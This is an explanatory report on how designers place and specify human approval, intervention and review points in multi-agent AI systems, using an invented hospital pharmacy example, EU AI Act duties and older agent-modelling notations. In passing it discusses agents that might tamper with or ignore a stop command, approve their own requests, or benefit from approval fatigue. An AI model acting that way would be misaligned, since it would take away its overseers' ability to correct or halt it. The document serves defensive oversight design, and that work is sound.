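# Human control points in multi-agent AI systems: how designers choose, specify and check them before deployment

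## What a human control point is and when designers choose it

A human control point is a specified place in a system's operation where a person approves an action, can intervene in work under way, or reviews the result. One example is the second signature on a large bank transfer. Designers now have to place such points in software where several AI agents share a job and send their results straight into other systems, and they must place most of them before the system goes live.

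A control point is narrower than human oversight and easier to check, because an engineer can mark it on a diagram and a tester can find out whether the software stops there. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use "human oversight" for the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines it more strictly in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its definition requires at least one person to be watching the system, judging its decisions and able to step in. Terms for control points also vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses "checkpoints", while *Externalization in LLM Agents*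 (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, uses "intervention points" and "approval gates" for much the same thing.

### Agents, tool calls and the workflow graph

An agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that chooses and carries out actions with tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists more features: an agent breaks a goal into subtasks, calls outside software, works through intermediate steps without asking about each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. Control points exist mainly because agents change things outside themselves. An agent that sends emails, moves money or edits a database can do damage directly, whereas a wrong sentence on a screen does no damage until somebody acts on it.

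A tool call is an agent's request to run an outside function, such as sending an email or placing an order. The model only produces text that names the function and fills in its arguments. Other software, which Zhu and Cai (2026) call the harness in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, handles the credentials and passes the action on. Human approval depends on the gap between the request and its execution. This gap is normally far too short to notice, but ordinary code can hold the call there and wait for a person.

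An orchestrator is the component that assigns work to agents and combines their results. Engineers draw the system as a workflow graph, a diagram of the steps, including any that run in parallel, and the data passed between them. IMDA describes three simple patterns: agents in sequence, each taking the previous one's output; a supervising agent that calls on specialists; and a "swarm" whose members work at the same time and hand tasks to each other. Many systems mix these patterns.

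Adding agents makes the person's job harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that actions and messages multiply with the number of agents, and that the behaviour that matters is harder to follow because it is spread across several of them. Mitchell and colleagues add a kind of failure that a lone agent cannot have, in which one agent fails to pass on information that another needs, or the other fails to ask for it. When this happens, each agent's own output may still look fine.

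### A hospital's drug supply

The following system is invented, and every figure in it is illustrative. A hospital wants software to keep its pharmacy supplied. An orchestrator starts three agents, which work in parallel and write what they find to a shared record:

- The stock agent compares the shelves with expected use and notes which drugs will run short.
- The supplier agent collects prices, available quantities and delivery dates.
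- The substitution agent looks for a drug that could replace one in short supply.

An ordering agent then uses the record to place 200 orders a day, change drug substitutions in the prescribing system (the software in which doctors choose drugs for patients) and email suppliers. A procurement officer and a pharmacist are available to supervise. The pharmacist has 60 minutes a day for reviews that take 3 minutes each, which allows 20 reviews, or one for every ten orders.

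On the workflow graph, three branches meet at the shared record, a single line runs from there to the ordering agent, and three lines lead to the outside world. Those last three lines represent orders, supplier emails and substitutions, which differ in how far they can be reversed. The officer can cancel an order until the supplier ships it, but nobody can unsend an email. After a substitution, a pharmacist can restore the old database entry in seconds, but can't take back a dose that a patient has already swallowed. An action is irreversible if nobody can reasonably undo its effects, so a substitution can be irreversible even when the database entry can be restored. IMDA lists sending communications as an irreversible action, alongside payments and permanent deletion. The supplier emails therefore deserve a second look, although they look like the most harmless thing the agent does.

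### What the person can still change

Approval is a decision a person must make before an action goes ahead. The officer can refuse an order or, if the design allows it, correct the quantity. IMDA suggests a plain approve-or-reject choice for simple actions such as opening a database, the option to edit complex items such as an agent's plan, and possibly a written justification where the risk is high. How much the officer can catch depends on what she is asked to approve. Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument at a lower level, and that an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the officer approves "reorder all antibiotics with less than ten days' stock", she cannot see that the agent will later enter 4,000 vials instead of 400.

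Intervention means a person stops, corrects or takes over work in progress. It does not undo what the agent has already finished. If the officer halts the agent after it has sent 12 of 30 supplier emails, she prevents the other 18 but still has to explain the 12 that went out.

Review is a person's inspection of finished work, with or without the power to hold it back. Without that power, the reviewer can't change the work before it takes effect. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of public templates on the automation platform n8n, separates workflows in which a model writes an email and saves it as a draft from workflows in which the model sends it. An officer who reviews the draft can still change what the supplier receives. If she reads the same email after it has been sent, her review can lead to an apology or to better instructions for future emails.

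Escalation passes a case from an agent to a person when a stated condition, the trigger, holds. What that person can still change depends on whether the agent halts at the trigger or carries on. Typical triggers, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents*, are sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or confidence below a threshold. Designers have to build these triggers in. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases by itself, because software with no explicit mechanism for deferring to a person can register high uncertainty and continue anyway. In the architecture of *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), reviews come from checkpoints in the specification, from the orchestrator when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost, and from agents that are unsure. An agent's request goes first to the orchestrator, which decides whether a person sees it. In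 a hospital using this design, an agent's request for review of a doubtful substitution could therefore never reach the pharmacist.

Much of the literature uses two shorter phrases. A person is in the loop when an output cannot take effect without their sign-off, however routine the sign-off has become. A person is on the loop when the system reaches its result alone and the person may veto, change or confirm it from outside. This distinction, from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), is useful, but it describes a person's relation to one action, not to a whole system. The procurement officer could be in the loop for large orders and on the loop for emails. Practice is similarly mixed. In the public corpus behind *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), which covers the standing "loops" that replace step-by-step prompting, 36% of the loops include human approval, mostly for actions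 that are destructive, financial, external or in live systems. That figure doesn't measure how many errors the approvals caught.

### What specification settles and what design settles

Specification defines what the system must do and within what limits. For a control point, this includes what people must supervise, who supervises it and with what authority. Design determines how the parts fit together, including where in the workflow the control point sits and what information the person has there. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, draws a similar boundary for agent software in general. In the survey, requirements work defines the intended service, the authority that people delegate to the agent and the conditions for accepting its behaviour. Design work covers questions such as which decisions stay under program control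 and which boundaries limit the effects of tools.

A requirement for the hospital might say that no substitution takes effect in the prescribing system until a pharmacist has accepted it, and that the pharmacist may refuse it or choose another drug. This specifies the action, the person and her authority, but not where in the workflow she reviews the substitution. A designer could show her each candidate as soon as the substitution agent writes it to the shared record. This would give her time to think, but she would also use her 20 reviews on substitutions that turn out to be unnecessary because the supplier agent has found stock elsewhere. The designer could instead hold the ordering agent's tool call to the prescribing system for her review. She would then see only the entries that are about to take effect, in their exact form, but the agent may already have ordered the replacement drug,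 and a refusal would leave the hospital with a delivery it does not want. The requirement also leaves open what information she sees. She can check much more if she has the dose conversion and the list of wards that use the drug than if she has only the two drug names.

An approval button is quick to build, but when designers start with the screen, nobody has agreed on what the button means. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) argues for defining oversight first, because oversight makes accountability a design objective rather than something people assign after a failure. It also describes oversight as an underdeveloped category of requirement, and the counts by Ge and colleagues are consistent with this. Only 26 of their 355 papers contribute to requirements, the fewest for any of the five development stages they cover. The studies of safety and authority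 that they compare offer detailed ways to enforce an existing rule, but much less on how to arrive at one. An engineer today can find code for an approval gate more easily than a tested method for deciding which gates a hospital needs.

In its checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) calls for clearly defined and properly documented oversight in every case, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk to people's rights is high and lighter ones elsewhere.

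Choosing control points in advance is difficult because nobody can foresee everything agents will do. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents are flexible by design, so no one can list all their possible action sequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that failures from the interaction of several agents often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory. Designers can still list conditions that trigger a control point, even though they can't list every case. "Any order above ten times the usual quantity" covers orders that no designer has imagined, provided the software can evaluate the condition before the order leaves. Some supervision will still have to happen while the system runs, but developers can prepare for it beforehand. Those in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) were setting limits for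 their coding agents before they wrote the first prompt.

### When the control point arrives too late

Suppose the hospital skips this work and, after a bad month, adds a daily summary that the pharmacist reads at 17:00. At 09:10 the ordering agent changes a substitution. At 09:40 a doctor prescribes from the changed entry, and at 11:00 a nurse gives the dose. At 17:00 the pharmacist notices that the strength is wrong and restores the entry within a minute, but this is too late to help that patient. The EDPS considers oversight most consequential before an output takes effect, and here the change took effect that morning. Zhu and Cai call it "notification rather than control" when an agent commits an irreversible action before it asks.

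The obvious fix is to move the new control point earlier, but the software may have no place for it. As Ge and colleagues put it, a check governs only the interactions or effects that are visible at its boundary. An approval gate in the purchasing system would stop orders but not substitutions, which go through a different tool call to a different database. The ordering agent may also place the order, change the substitution and send the email in one uninterrupted routine. The hospital would then have to redesign the system by splitting the routine, storing the half-finished state and making sure that the agent can resume hours later, when the prices in the record may be out of date.

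*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes moving the human step out of the individual application and into a separate layer that many agents share. Adding a human step late should then take less work, since the hospital would change a rule in the layer and leave the workflow alone. But the layer can pause only the actions that pass through it, so designers still have to decide early to route all consequential tool calls that way.

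### The questions a method must answer

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* sorts the design of a human step by the condition for intervening, the role that responds, the kind of interaction and the channel that carries it. For the hospital, a method of choosing control points has to produce answers to five questions:

1. Which actions need a person? The pharmacist cannot look at 200 orders, and perhaps most of them do not need her.
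2. At what moment does the person act: on the plan, on the entry in the shared record, on the tool call, or afterwards?
3. Which person? The officer can judge a price but not a dose.
4. What information does that person need in order to decide in about three minutes?
5. What happens if nobody answers?

It is easy to forget to specify what happens when nobody answers an approval request, and no single rule covers every case. IMDA recommends denying the action by default when, for example, the human supervisors are unreachable. That is usually the cautious choice for a substitution, since the old entry stays in place. But if the hospital has two days' stock of a drug left, denying an order for more means it runs out by the third day. So the hospital has to decide for each action whether an unanswered request waits, lapses or goes to a deputy, and after how many minutes.

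## Deriving supervision requirements from roles and responsibility

A requirement in the specification is testable if somebody can describe, before the system exists, an observation that would show that the system breaks it. "A human shall oversee the system" is not testable, because a hospital could comply by having a pharmacist study every drug substitution or by having a manager open a dashboard once a month.

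The sentence becomes testable once it names four things:

- the actor, meaning the person who acts, by role
- the trigger that activates the control point
- the authority, meaning what that person may do, such as refuse, correct or stop
- the evidence, meaning the information she has when she decides and the record that remains afterwards

For substitutions in the hospital example, a first attempt might read: "When the ordering agent requests a change to a substitution, the prescribing system shall keep the old entry until a pharmacist accepts or refuses the change, and shall record her name, her decision and the time." A tester can request a change, leave it unanswered and check the database. The software fails if the new entry is already there. Each part of the requirement also rules out an easy way of complying. A click by the procurement officer would satisfy it if it didn't specify a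 pharmacist, and a screen whose only button is "OK" would pass if it left out "or refuses".

A designer using the four headings still has to work out which person to name and what that person needs to know.

### From a system pattern to a requirement

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, by Zhenyu Mao and colleagues, offers a four-step method for deriving supervision requirements from responsibility gaps, situations where no person can properly answer for what an AI system has done. The method is based on the idea that people can answer for an outcome only if they had decisive control over it and understood what was happening. A language model cannot answer for an outcome, even if it helped shape it. The designer therefore compares what each person is supposed to do with what the system lets them control and see, and writes a requirement wherever the two don't match.

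In step one, the designer describes the system by its control frequency and transparency. Control frequency is how often people can intervene or adjust the system's work, and transparency is how much of its reasoning and uncertainty they can see. Each is either high or low, which gives four system patterns. The designer can add other relevant factors, such as how sensitive the data is.

Step two describes each person's role, again on two scales: authority (operational, supervisory or audit) and mode of interaction (active control, approval, monitoring or correction). Some of the twelve combinations make little sense. An auditor who approved results, for example, would later audit her own decisions. Mao and colleagues keep five common roles, which are operator, maintainer, reviewer, coordinator and auditor. They use "reviewer" in a narrower sense, to mean a supervisor who approves results,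 while the coordinator monitors the process.

In step three, the designer pairs the system pattern with each role and identifies what could go wrong with responsibility in that pairing. A reference table lists a typical responsibility gap for each of the 20 possible pairs. The gaps for the person who approves results are as follows.

| System pattern | Control | Transparency | Typical gap for the person who approves |
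|---|---|---|---|
| Co-generation | High | High | Several people check the same thing, and it is unclear whose check counts |
| Blind steering | High | Low | She must approve opaque results without enough explanation |
| Review and approve | Low | High | She depends on partial or unreliable evidence from the model |
| Autonomous generation | Low | Low | She formally approves results that she has no authority to change |

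In step four, the team turns each gap into requirements, using whatever technique it already knows. The worked example uses goal-oriented requirements engineering, a standard approach. The analyst states a main goal, splits it into smaller goals, and assigns each to a person or component. The analyst then lists the obstacles to reaching each goal and writes a requirement to address each obstacle. Teams that work from scenarios can instead write one in which people and software avoid the gap.

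### The paralegal and the senior lawyer

In the worked example, a law firm uses an assistant that reviews draft contracts clause by clause, flags risks and proposes revisions. Nobody steers it while it works, and its suggestions are often plausible but hard to trace to a legal rule or precedent. Control and transparency are therefore both low, which makes the pattern autonomous generation. The contracts are also highly sensitive. A paralegal approves or modifies each suggestion, while a senior lawyer oversees the whole process and rarely intervenes on individual clauses.

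The paralegal's pairing has an accountability gap because she signs off revisions without the evidence to judge much more than whether they look plausible. This fits the reference table only loosely, since she is allowed to change the text. The senior lawyer's pairing has an ownership gap. He knows the assistant is at work, but he cannot see how it arrives at its suggestions and has no defined way to take charge of them, so responsibility is shared without anyone claiming it.

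The main goal is that people review and approve the assistant's revisions on the basis of traceable evidence. From the obstacles to that goal, Mao and colleagues derive four requirements:

- The assistant shows source references, confidence indicators and a short summary of its reasoning for every suggested revision.
- The paralegal verifies that each change has adequate support before she approves it.
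- The assistant keeps detailed logs of its reasoning steps and sources.
- The senior lawyer audits those logs periodically.

This result is useful because it pairs each human duty with a software duty that makes it possible to carry out. If the firm had only appointed a paralegal to "check the AI", she would have had nothing to check against. The references are probably more useful to her than the reasoning summaries, because she can open a cited precedent and read it but has no comparable way to check a summary. In the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite research by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

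The two human duties are still weak requirements. A tester can check whether a source reference appears on the screen, but "adequate" support and "periodic" audits are too vague to test. The senior lawyer's requirement also gives him no power to act on a bad log entry, although it should have supplied that missing authority. The method identified the right people and the right information, but the analyst still has to word the requirements precisely.

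### Two requirements for the hospital

Mao and colleagues normally assign one pattern to a whole system. But the hospital's ordering agent affects the outside world in three quite different ways, so it makes more sense to repeat the analysis for each kind of action. The details below are invented and the figures are illustrative.

Suppose that a proposed substitution reaches the pharmacist as two drug names and one line of explanation. Nobody steers the agents while they work, so control and transparency are both low, and a mistake could hurt a patient. The pharmacist has supervisory authority and approves the change. She also has only three minutes for each review, which belongs in the description of her role because workload affects whether she can do the job. The gap is that she would answer for a dose she had no time to check. The obstacle is the time she would need to look up strengths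 and conversions herself. The first attempt at a requirement therefore needs more evidence in it, and a rule for silence:

> When the ordering agent requests a change to a substitution, the prescribing system shall keep the current entry until a pharmacist accepts the change, refuses it or chooses another drug. The request shall show both drugs with their strengths, the dose conversion, the wards that use the drug, and the source of each figure. The system shall record the pharmacist's name and decision, the time, and the exact entry she saw. If no pharmacist decides within four hours, the system shall keep the current entry and alert the deputy.

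Orders have a different problem. Suppose the procurement officer sees a list of the day's orders and can cancel any that the supplier hasn't shipped, which makes her a coordinator in the method's terms. The pharmacist knows how much of a drug the wards use, but she doesn't see the list. When 4,000 vials arrive instead of the usual 400, it turns out that the officer took the quantity to reflect clinical need, and that the pharmacist thought purchasing checked quantities. This is an ownership gap, and the hospital can close it by giving the decision to one of them:

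> When the ordering agent requests at least five times the usual quantity of a drug, the purchasing system shall hold the order until the procurement officer approves it, corrects the quantity or refuses it. The request shall show the usual quantity, the current stock and the expected use. The system shall record the officer's name, her decision, the time and the quantity sent to the supplier. If she does not decide within two hours, the system shall send the request to the pharmacist.

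Exact wording lets testers check the threshold before the system goes live. A rule for orders "above ten times the usual quantity" would miss the order for 4,000 vials, because 4,000 is exactly ten times the usual 400. A tester who tries values around the limit will find this, but couldn't do the same with a rule about "unusually large orders" because it sets no limit.

The tester can confirm that the software waits, all the options work and the record is complete. Only tests with people can show whether the pharmacist would notice a wrong dose conversion.

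The supplier emails show a limit of the method. The analyst examines pairs of a system pattern and a human role, so if the hospital never gave anyone a role in supplier emails, she has no pair to examine. An attentive analyst may notice the gap, but none of the four steps requires her to look for it. Hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms, is better suited to finding an action that nobody supervises.

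### What the user study measured

Mao and colleagues tested their method against ordinary goal-oriented analysis, which used the same five steps without the patterns, roles and gaps. They recruited 24 people: 17 computer science students, three software engineers, two quantitative analysts and two early-career researchers. Every participant used both methods.

The participants analysed two fictional systems for clinical documentation. In one, a doctor and an AI assistant work out a treatment plan together, and the doctor approves it. In the other, software writes follow-up instructions and sends them to discharged patients, while staff review statistics and an occasional sample. Half the participants applied the ordinary method to the treatment plans and the new method to the follow-up messages, and the other half did the opposite.

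Afterwards the participants rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the new method was better on six qualities and overall. Two outside experts also scored the requirements the participants had written, without knowing which method had produced each document. They scored separately, then settled their differences by discussion. The table gives the mean scores.

| Quality | Participants: "the new method is better" (3 = neutral) | Experts: ordinary method | Experts: new method |
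|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.33 | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Consistency | 4.04 | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Process traceability | 4.08 | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Feasibility | 3.63 | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Representational traceability | 4.46 | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Conformance | 4.17 | 4.21 | 4.58 |
| Overall | 4.33 | 3.71 | 3.88 |

The expert scores improved on everything except process traceability, which is whether a reader can follow the reasoning from the analysis to the finished requirement. That score fell slightly, from 3.79 to 3.71, and Mao and colleagues report no significance test for the expert scores, so it is fair to read this as no improvement. The result is still awkward because tracing requirements back to gaps is much of the method's purpose, and participants believed the method had helped them do it. Mao and colleagues suggest that the method has more intermediate steps to connect, that two of these run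 in parallel and are hard to record as one chain, and that the instructions may not have stressed recording the links. They cannot yet tell whether the method or the study materials are at fault. Poor traceability would matter to the hospital if, two years later, a new manager wanted to drop the pharmacist's approval and nobody could say which gap it was meant to close.

The largest gains were in consistency and in representational traceability, which is whether the document itself shows explicit links between patterns, roles, gaps and requirements. Participants reported that the new method, with its extra steps, took about 31 minutes on average, compared with 29 for the ordinary one, although individuals ranged from 26 minutes slower to 20 minutes faster.

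There are reasons to discount these gains somewhat. In the study, everyone did the ordinary analysis first and the new one second, with only the order of the scenarios varied, so participants had already practised the five steps once when they came to the new method. The questionnaire contained only statements in favour of the new method, which tends to encourage agreement. Conformance also partly means agreement with the documentation structure that the new method prescribes, which gave people who followed it an advantage.

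Even without these problems, ratings of perceived quality could show only that people with little experience can use the method and that experts find the resulting documents more coherent, not that a requirement is correct or that a pharmacist working under it would catch more errors. The raters also didn't score verifiability, the formal name for testability, although the international requirements standard from which the study took its qualities includes it.

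The completeness scores matter most for choosing control points. Participants thought the new method made their analysis more complete, but the experts saw almost no difference (3.67 against 3.63). Mao and colleagues conclude that the method helped people connect the concerns they had identified more than it helped them find new ones. A hospital could reasonably use it to write up control points, but would be unwise to rely on it to discover them. The method also hasn't been validated in real industrial projects, where clear documentation is not always enough. Mao and colleagues mention reports of organisations shifting liability for AI errors onto a designated reviewer even though the documentation was transparent. If a requirement names the pharmacist but she has no time to do the work, it gives the hospital someone to blame without making the patient safer.

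### What Article 14 requires

So far the hospital has chosen its own goals, but some come from the law. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that systems it classes as high-risk be designed so that humans can oversee them. This duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital.

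The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as it stood on 27 July 2026 and marks no change to it from that summer's amendment of the Act. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build a measure into the system, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

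- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

These duties do not apply yet. The amended *Article 113* sets 2 December 2027 as the date for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), meaning the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU product-safety law (Annex I), which matches the last main milestone in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus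 on AI* (2026), points to delays in preparing technical standards that would have given providers ready-made solutions. Until those standards arrive, design teams have to translate these duties into requirements themselves.

The hospital's software might not count as high-risk. One way a system can qualify is as a safety component of a regulated product, but the amending law's recitals limit this to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and exclude those that serve only automation or efficiency. A tool that only reorders stock seems to be excluded. Software that changes what doctors can prescribe is harder to classify, and it might also qualify as a medical device in its own right. The hospital needs legal advice on this, but the list above is useful to its designers either way.

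### From a legal duty to a requirement

The duty to provide a stop function shows how much work the translation involves. The article doesn't define a safe state, and for the ordering agent this is a real question, because it may have ordered a replacement drug and not yet changed the substitution. Its designers might write:

> When the procurement officer or the pharmacist presses "stop", the software that executes tool calls shall block all new calls by the ordering agent within two seconds. Substitutions that have not taken effect shall remain unchanged. The system shall list every order placed and every email sent that day, and mark those with unfinished related steps.

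A tester can press the button halfway through a batch of 30 emails and count how many still go out. The requirement places the stop in the software that executes the calls because a message asking the agent to stop would work only if the agent complied. Bengio and colleagues likewise recommend that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them.

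Some duties, such as staying aware of automation bias, concern a person's state of mind and cannot be checked by inspecting the software. The hospital can still require things that may support that awareness, such as training or a screen that shows the pharmacist the evidence before the agent's recommendation. It then has to observe her behaviour to find out whether these measures work.

Article 14 also gives little guidance on where control points belong. Its fourth duty would fit a pharmacist who can refuse a substitution beforehand and, it seems, one who can only reverse it afterwards. The stated aim of preventing or minimising risks to health favours approval beforehand, since a reversal can come too late for the patient. But a designer could not reach that conclusion from the article alone, without knowing how the hospital works.

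The Act is far more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a public place. When such a system identifies somebody, the deployer may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it, except in police, border and asylum uses where this requirement is disproportionate under the law. Elsewhere, the Act lets the organisations involved decide much about who checks, how many people check and when. Under *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but they can organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures. These articles do not specify whether the hospital should spend the pharmacist's 20 daily reviews on substitutions or on orders.

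### When agents cross organisations

The human-oversight principle in the Singapore Consensus companion report deals more directly with where to place human decisions, though it has no legal force and Bengio and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. It calls for structured human decisions at defined points, which designers choose according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. People can approve actions in advance, monitor them, review finished actions in batches, or oversee them with help from another AI system. Agent developers build the interfaces and the means for an agent to pause and ask, and deployers choose the combination of oversight methods that suits their work.

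The principle also allows developers to relax approvals as agents prove reliable, but a requirement based on it needs care. Suppose the hospital drops approval for a class of substitutions once the pharmacist has refused fewer than 1% of the last 500. A low refusal rate may mean that the agent is good, or that she has stopped reading. Bengio and colleagues report that both Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability: people who get used to confirmation prompts begin to approve without scrutiny. The hospital could therefore drop approval because the pharmacist had stopped checking the substitutions. A better requirement would base the decision on an independent check, for instance by a second pharmacist who re-examines a sample of the accepted substitutions.

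When agents work across organisational boundaries or delegate to other agents, the principle makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for coherent oversight. Suppose the hospital's ordering agent requests 400 vials of 5 mg, and a wholesaler's agent finds these out of stock and offers 200 vials of 10 mg. Both agents may treat the order as complete because the total amount of drug is the same, but a nurse used to 5 mg vials could give a double dose. If the hospital's orchestrator manages the whole exchange, the hospital must make sure somebody checks the substitution.

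The rule is less clear if the wholesaler runs its own orchestrator, because two organisations then each operate a layer and neither controls the whole chain. The hospital can still protect its side by requiring that any change an outside agent makes to the drug, strength or quantity go back, as a new request, to the person who approves such requests. This works only if the wholesaler reports each change in a form the hospital's software can compare with the original order, so the hospital needs the wholesaler's agreement.

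## Modelling agents, people and their dependence on each other

The hospital's requirement for substitutions names the pharmacist, her options and the evidence on her screen, but it covers only one action. It doesn't show that a doctor relies on her decision, or that she relies on a figure from the software she is checking. A model of the whole system, drawn before anyone writes code, can show these relationships and help the designer notice a task that nobody supervises.

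Engineers have built such models since the late 1990s in a field called agent-oriented software engineering. The agents of that time were conventional programs, but their designers also had to work out who does what and with whose permission. Three of their notations, Gaia, Tropos and Moise+, can each express a pharmacist's right to approve, each in a different part of the model.

### Gaia: roles with duties and rights

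Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny set out most of Gaia in *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (1999) and named it a year later in *The Gaia Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*. They treat a system as an organisation made up of roles. A role is like the office of prime minister, which exists regardless of who holds it. A holder may have several roles and may share a role with others.

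The analyst describes each role by its protocols, permissions and responsibilities. Protocols are the ways the role interacts with other roles. Permissions cover the information it may read, change or generate. Responsibilities are either liveness properties, which require that something good happens, or safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens while the system runs.

The worked example is a British Telecom process for quoting the price of a network. A role called QuoteManager reads the customer's credit rating and a flag that shows whether the service is legal, then generates a quote. Its two safety properties are that it gives no quote if the credit rating is bad and none if the service is illegal. Both act much like control points. However, the design department starts work while the legal department is still checking, so an illegal request can waste design time before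 it is stopped.

In the same notation, the pharmacist's role might look like this:

```
ROLE: SubstitutionReviewer
Protocols:    ReceiveRequest, Decide
Permissions:  reads      proposedEntry, doseConversion, wards
              generates  approvedEntry   // nil if she refuses
Liveness:     (ReceiveRequest . Decide)^ω
Safety:       newEntry = nil  or  newEntry = approvedEntry
```

The dot means "followed by", and ω means the sequence repeats forever. Her right to approve depends on the permissions, which let her generate an approved entry, and the safety property, which allows only that entry into the prescribing system. An agent that changed the strength after her approval would therefore violate the safety property. During design, the analyst turns safety properties into conditions that must hold before and after each service, so the programmer knows that the database update must first check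 for her approval.

The schema does not show that the reviewer is a person. In the British Telecom design, the legal department becomes a role called LegalAdvisor and then a type of software agent. Designers may also combine closely related roles in one agent for convenience or efficiency. If they combined the ordering role with SubstitutionReviewer, the ordering agent would approve its own requests and the schema would still look correct.

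The notation also cannot express the pharmacist's 60 minutes a day. Wooldridge and colleagues recognise that a role in a human organisation may have a budget of money or effort, but they limit permissions to information and leave a richer model of resources for later. The ω in the liveness line means that she makes decisions without a break, which is reasonable for a program but not for someone with a shift and other duties.

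### Tropos: who depends on whom

*Tropos* (Bresciani, Perini and colleagues, 2004) starts from actors, which may be people, organisations, software or roles. Actors depend on each other to reach a goal, carry out a plan or supply a resource. The actor that needs something is the depender, the actor that provides it is the dependee, and the goal, plan or resource is the dependum. A dependency lets the depender achieve more than it could alone, but also makes it vulnerable if the dependee fails to deliver.

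The analyst first models the people and organisations involved, without any software. In the worked example, a cultural information service for the government of Trentino in Italy, citizens depend on the government for the goal "taxes well spent". This is a softgoal in Tropos because it has no clear test of success. In the next phase, the analyst adds the planned system as another actor and works out what the others need from it.

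Some of the hospital's dependencies would be:

| Depender | Dependum | Dependee |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A correct entry in the prescribing system | Pharmacist |
| Ordering agent | A decision on a proposed substitution | Pharmacist |
| Pharmacist | The dose conversion and its source | Substitution agent |
| Procurement officer | The expected use of a drug | Stock agent |

The pharmacist is the dependee in two rows and the depender in another. She protects the doctor from a wrong substitution, but her main evidence comes from the agent that proposed the substitution. If the conversion is wrong and she has no other source, her approval adds little protection. A designer who sees this can add a dependency on an independent source, such as the hospital's drug reference. The problem is easier to spot in Tropos than in a set of Gaia schemas, because vulnerability is the main thing a Tropos diagram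 shows.

A dependency doesn't show whether the pharmacist may refuse. If the designer labels the dependum "approval", the model treats her as a supplier of approvals and every refusal as a failure to deliver. "Decision" is a better label, but the designer still has to record the pharmacist's options elsewhere. The diagram of actors doesn't show that she must decide before the database update, but the designer can add this later in a diagram of activities. Ge and colleagues also describe security requirements models that separate the actor expected to do a job from the actor permitted to do it. The hospital needs this distinction whenever somebody covers for the pharmacist.

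Bresciani and colleagues stress that in Tropos the stakeholders, not the design team, decide which goals they have. The designer should therefore ask the pharmacist what she wants from the system, and may learn that she would rather receive substitutions in two batches than one at a time. But the notation has no standard way to record how many decisions she can make in a day.

### Moise+: structure, plans and obligations

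Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier developed Moise+ in the early 2000s to describe an organisation separately from the agents that work in it. The description has three parts. The structural part sets out the roles, the lines of authority and communication between them, how many agents each role needs, and which roles one agent may hold at the same time. The functional part breaks a shared goal into subgoals that agents pursue in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives, and groups these subgoals into missions. The deontic part, which covers duties and permissions, states which roles may or must take on which missions.

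For substitutions, the hospital's designer could write:

- **Structure:** The roles are *orderer* and *reviewer*. The reviewer has authority over the orderer, there is always exactly one reviewer on duty, and nobody may hold both roles.
- **Plan:** The shared goal is "substitution settled". The orderer proposes a drug, the reviewer decides, and the orderer then either enters the chosen drug or keeps the old entry.
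- **Duties:** The orderer is permitted to take on the mission of proposing drugs and carrying out the decision. The reviewer is obliged to take on the mission of deciding, within four hours.

The human role belongs in the structure, while the right to approve is defined partly in the plan and partly in the duties. Gaia left a gap that let the ordering agent act as its own reviewer, and the ban on combining roles closes it.

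The subgoal's wording also matters, because plans in Moise+ consist of goals to achieve. If the designer named the subgoal "substitution approved", the pharmacist would be obliged to approve. Naming it "substitution decided" and adding a branch for refusal lets her choose.

Moise+ can specify that she must decide by a deadline, but it has no means of checking whether she can decide well in that time. If the agents proposed 40 substitutions in one morning, she would have 40 valid obligations under the model, although she has time for only 20 reviews a day.

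### Coactive Design: who can help with each subtask

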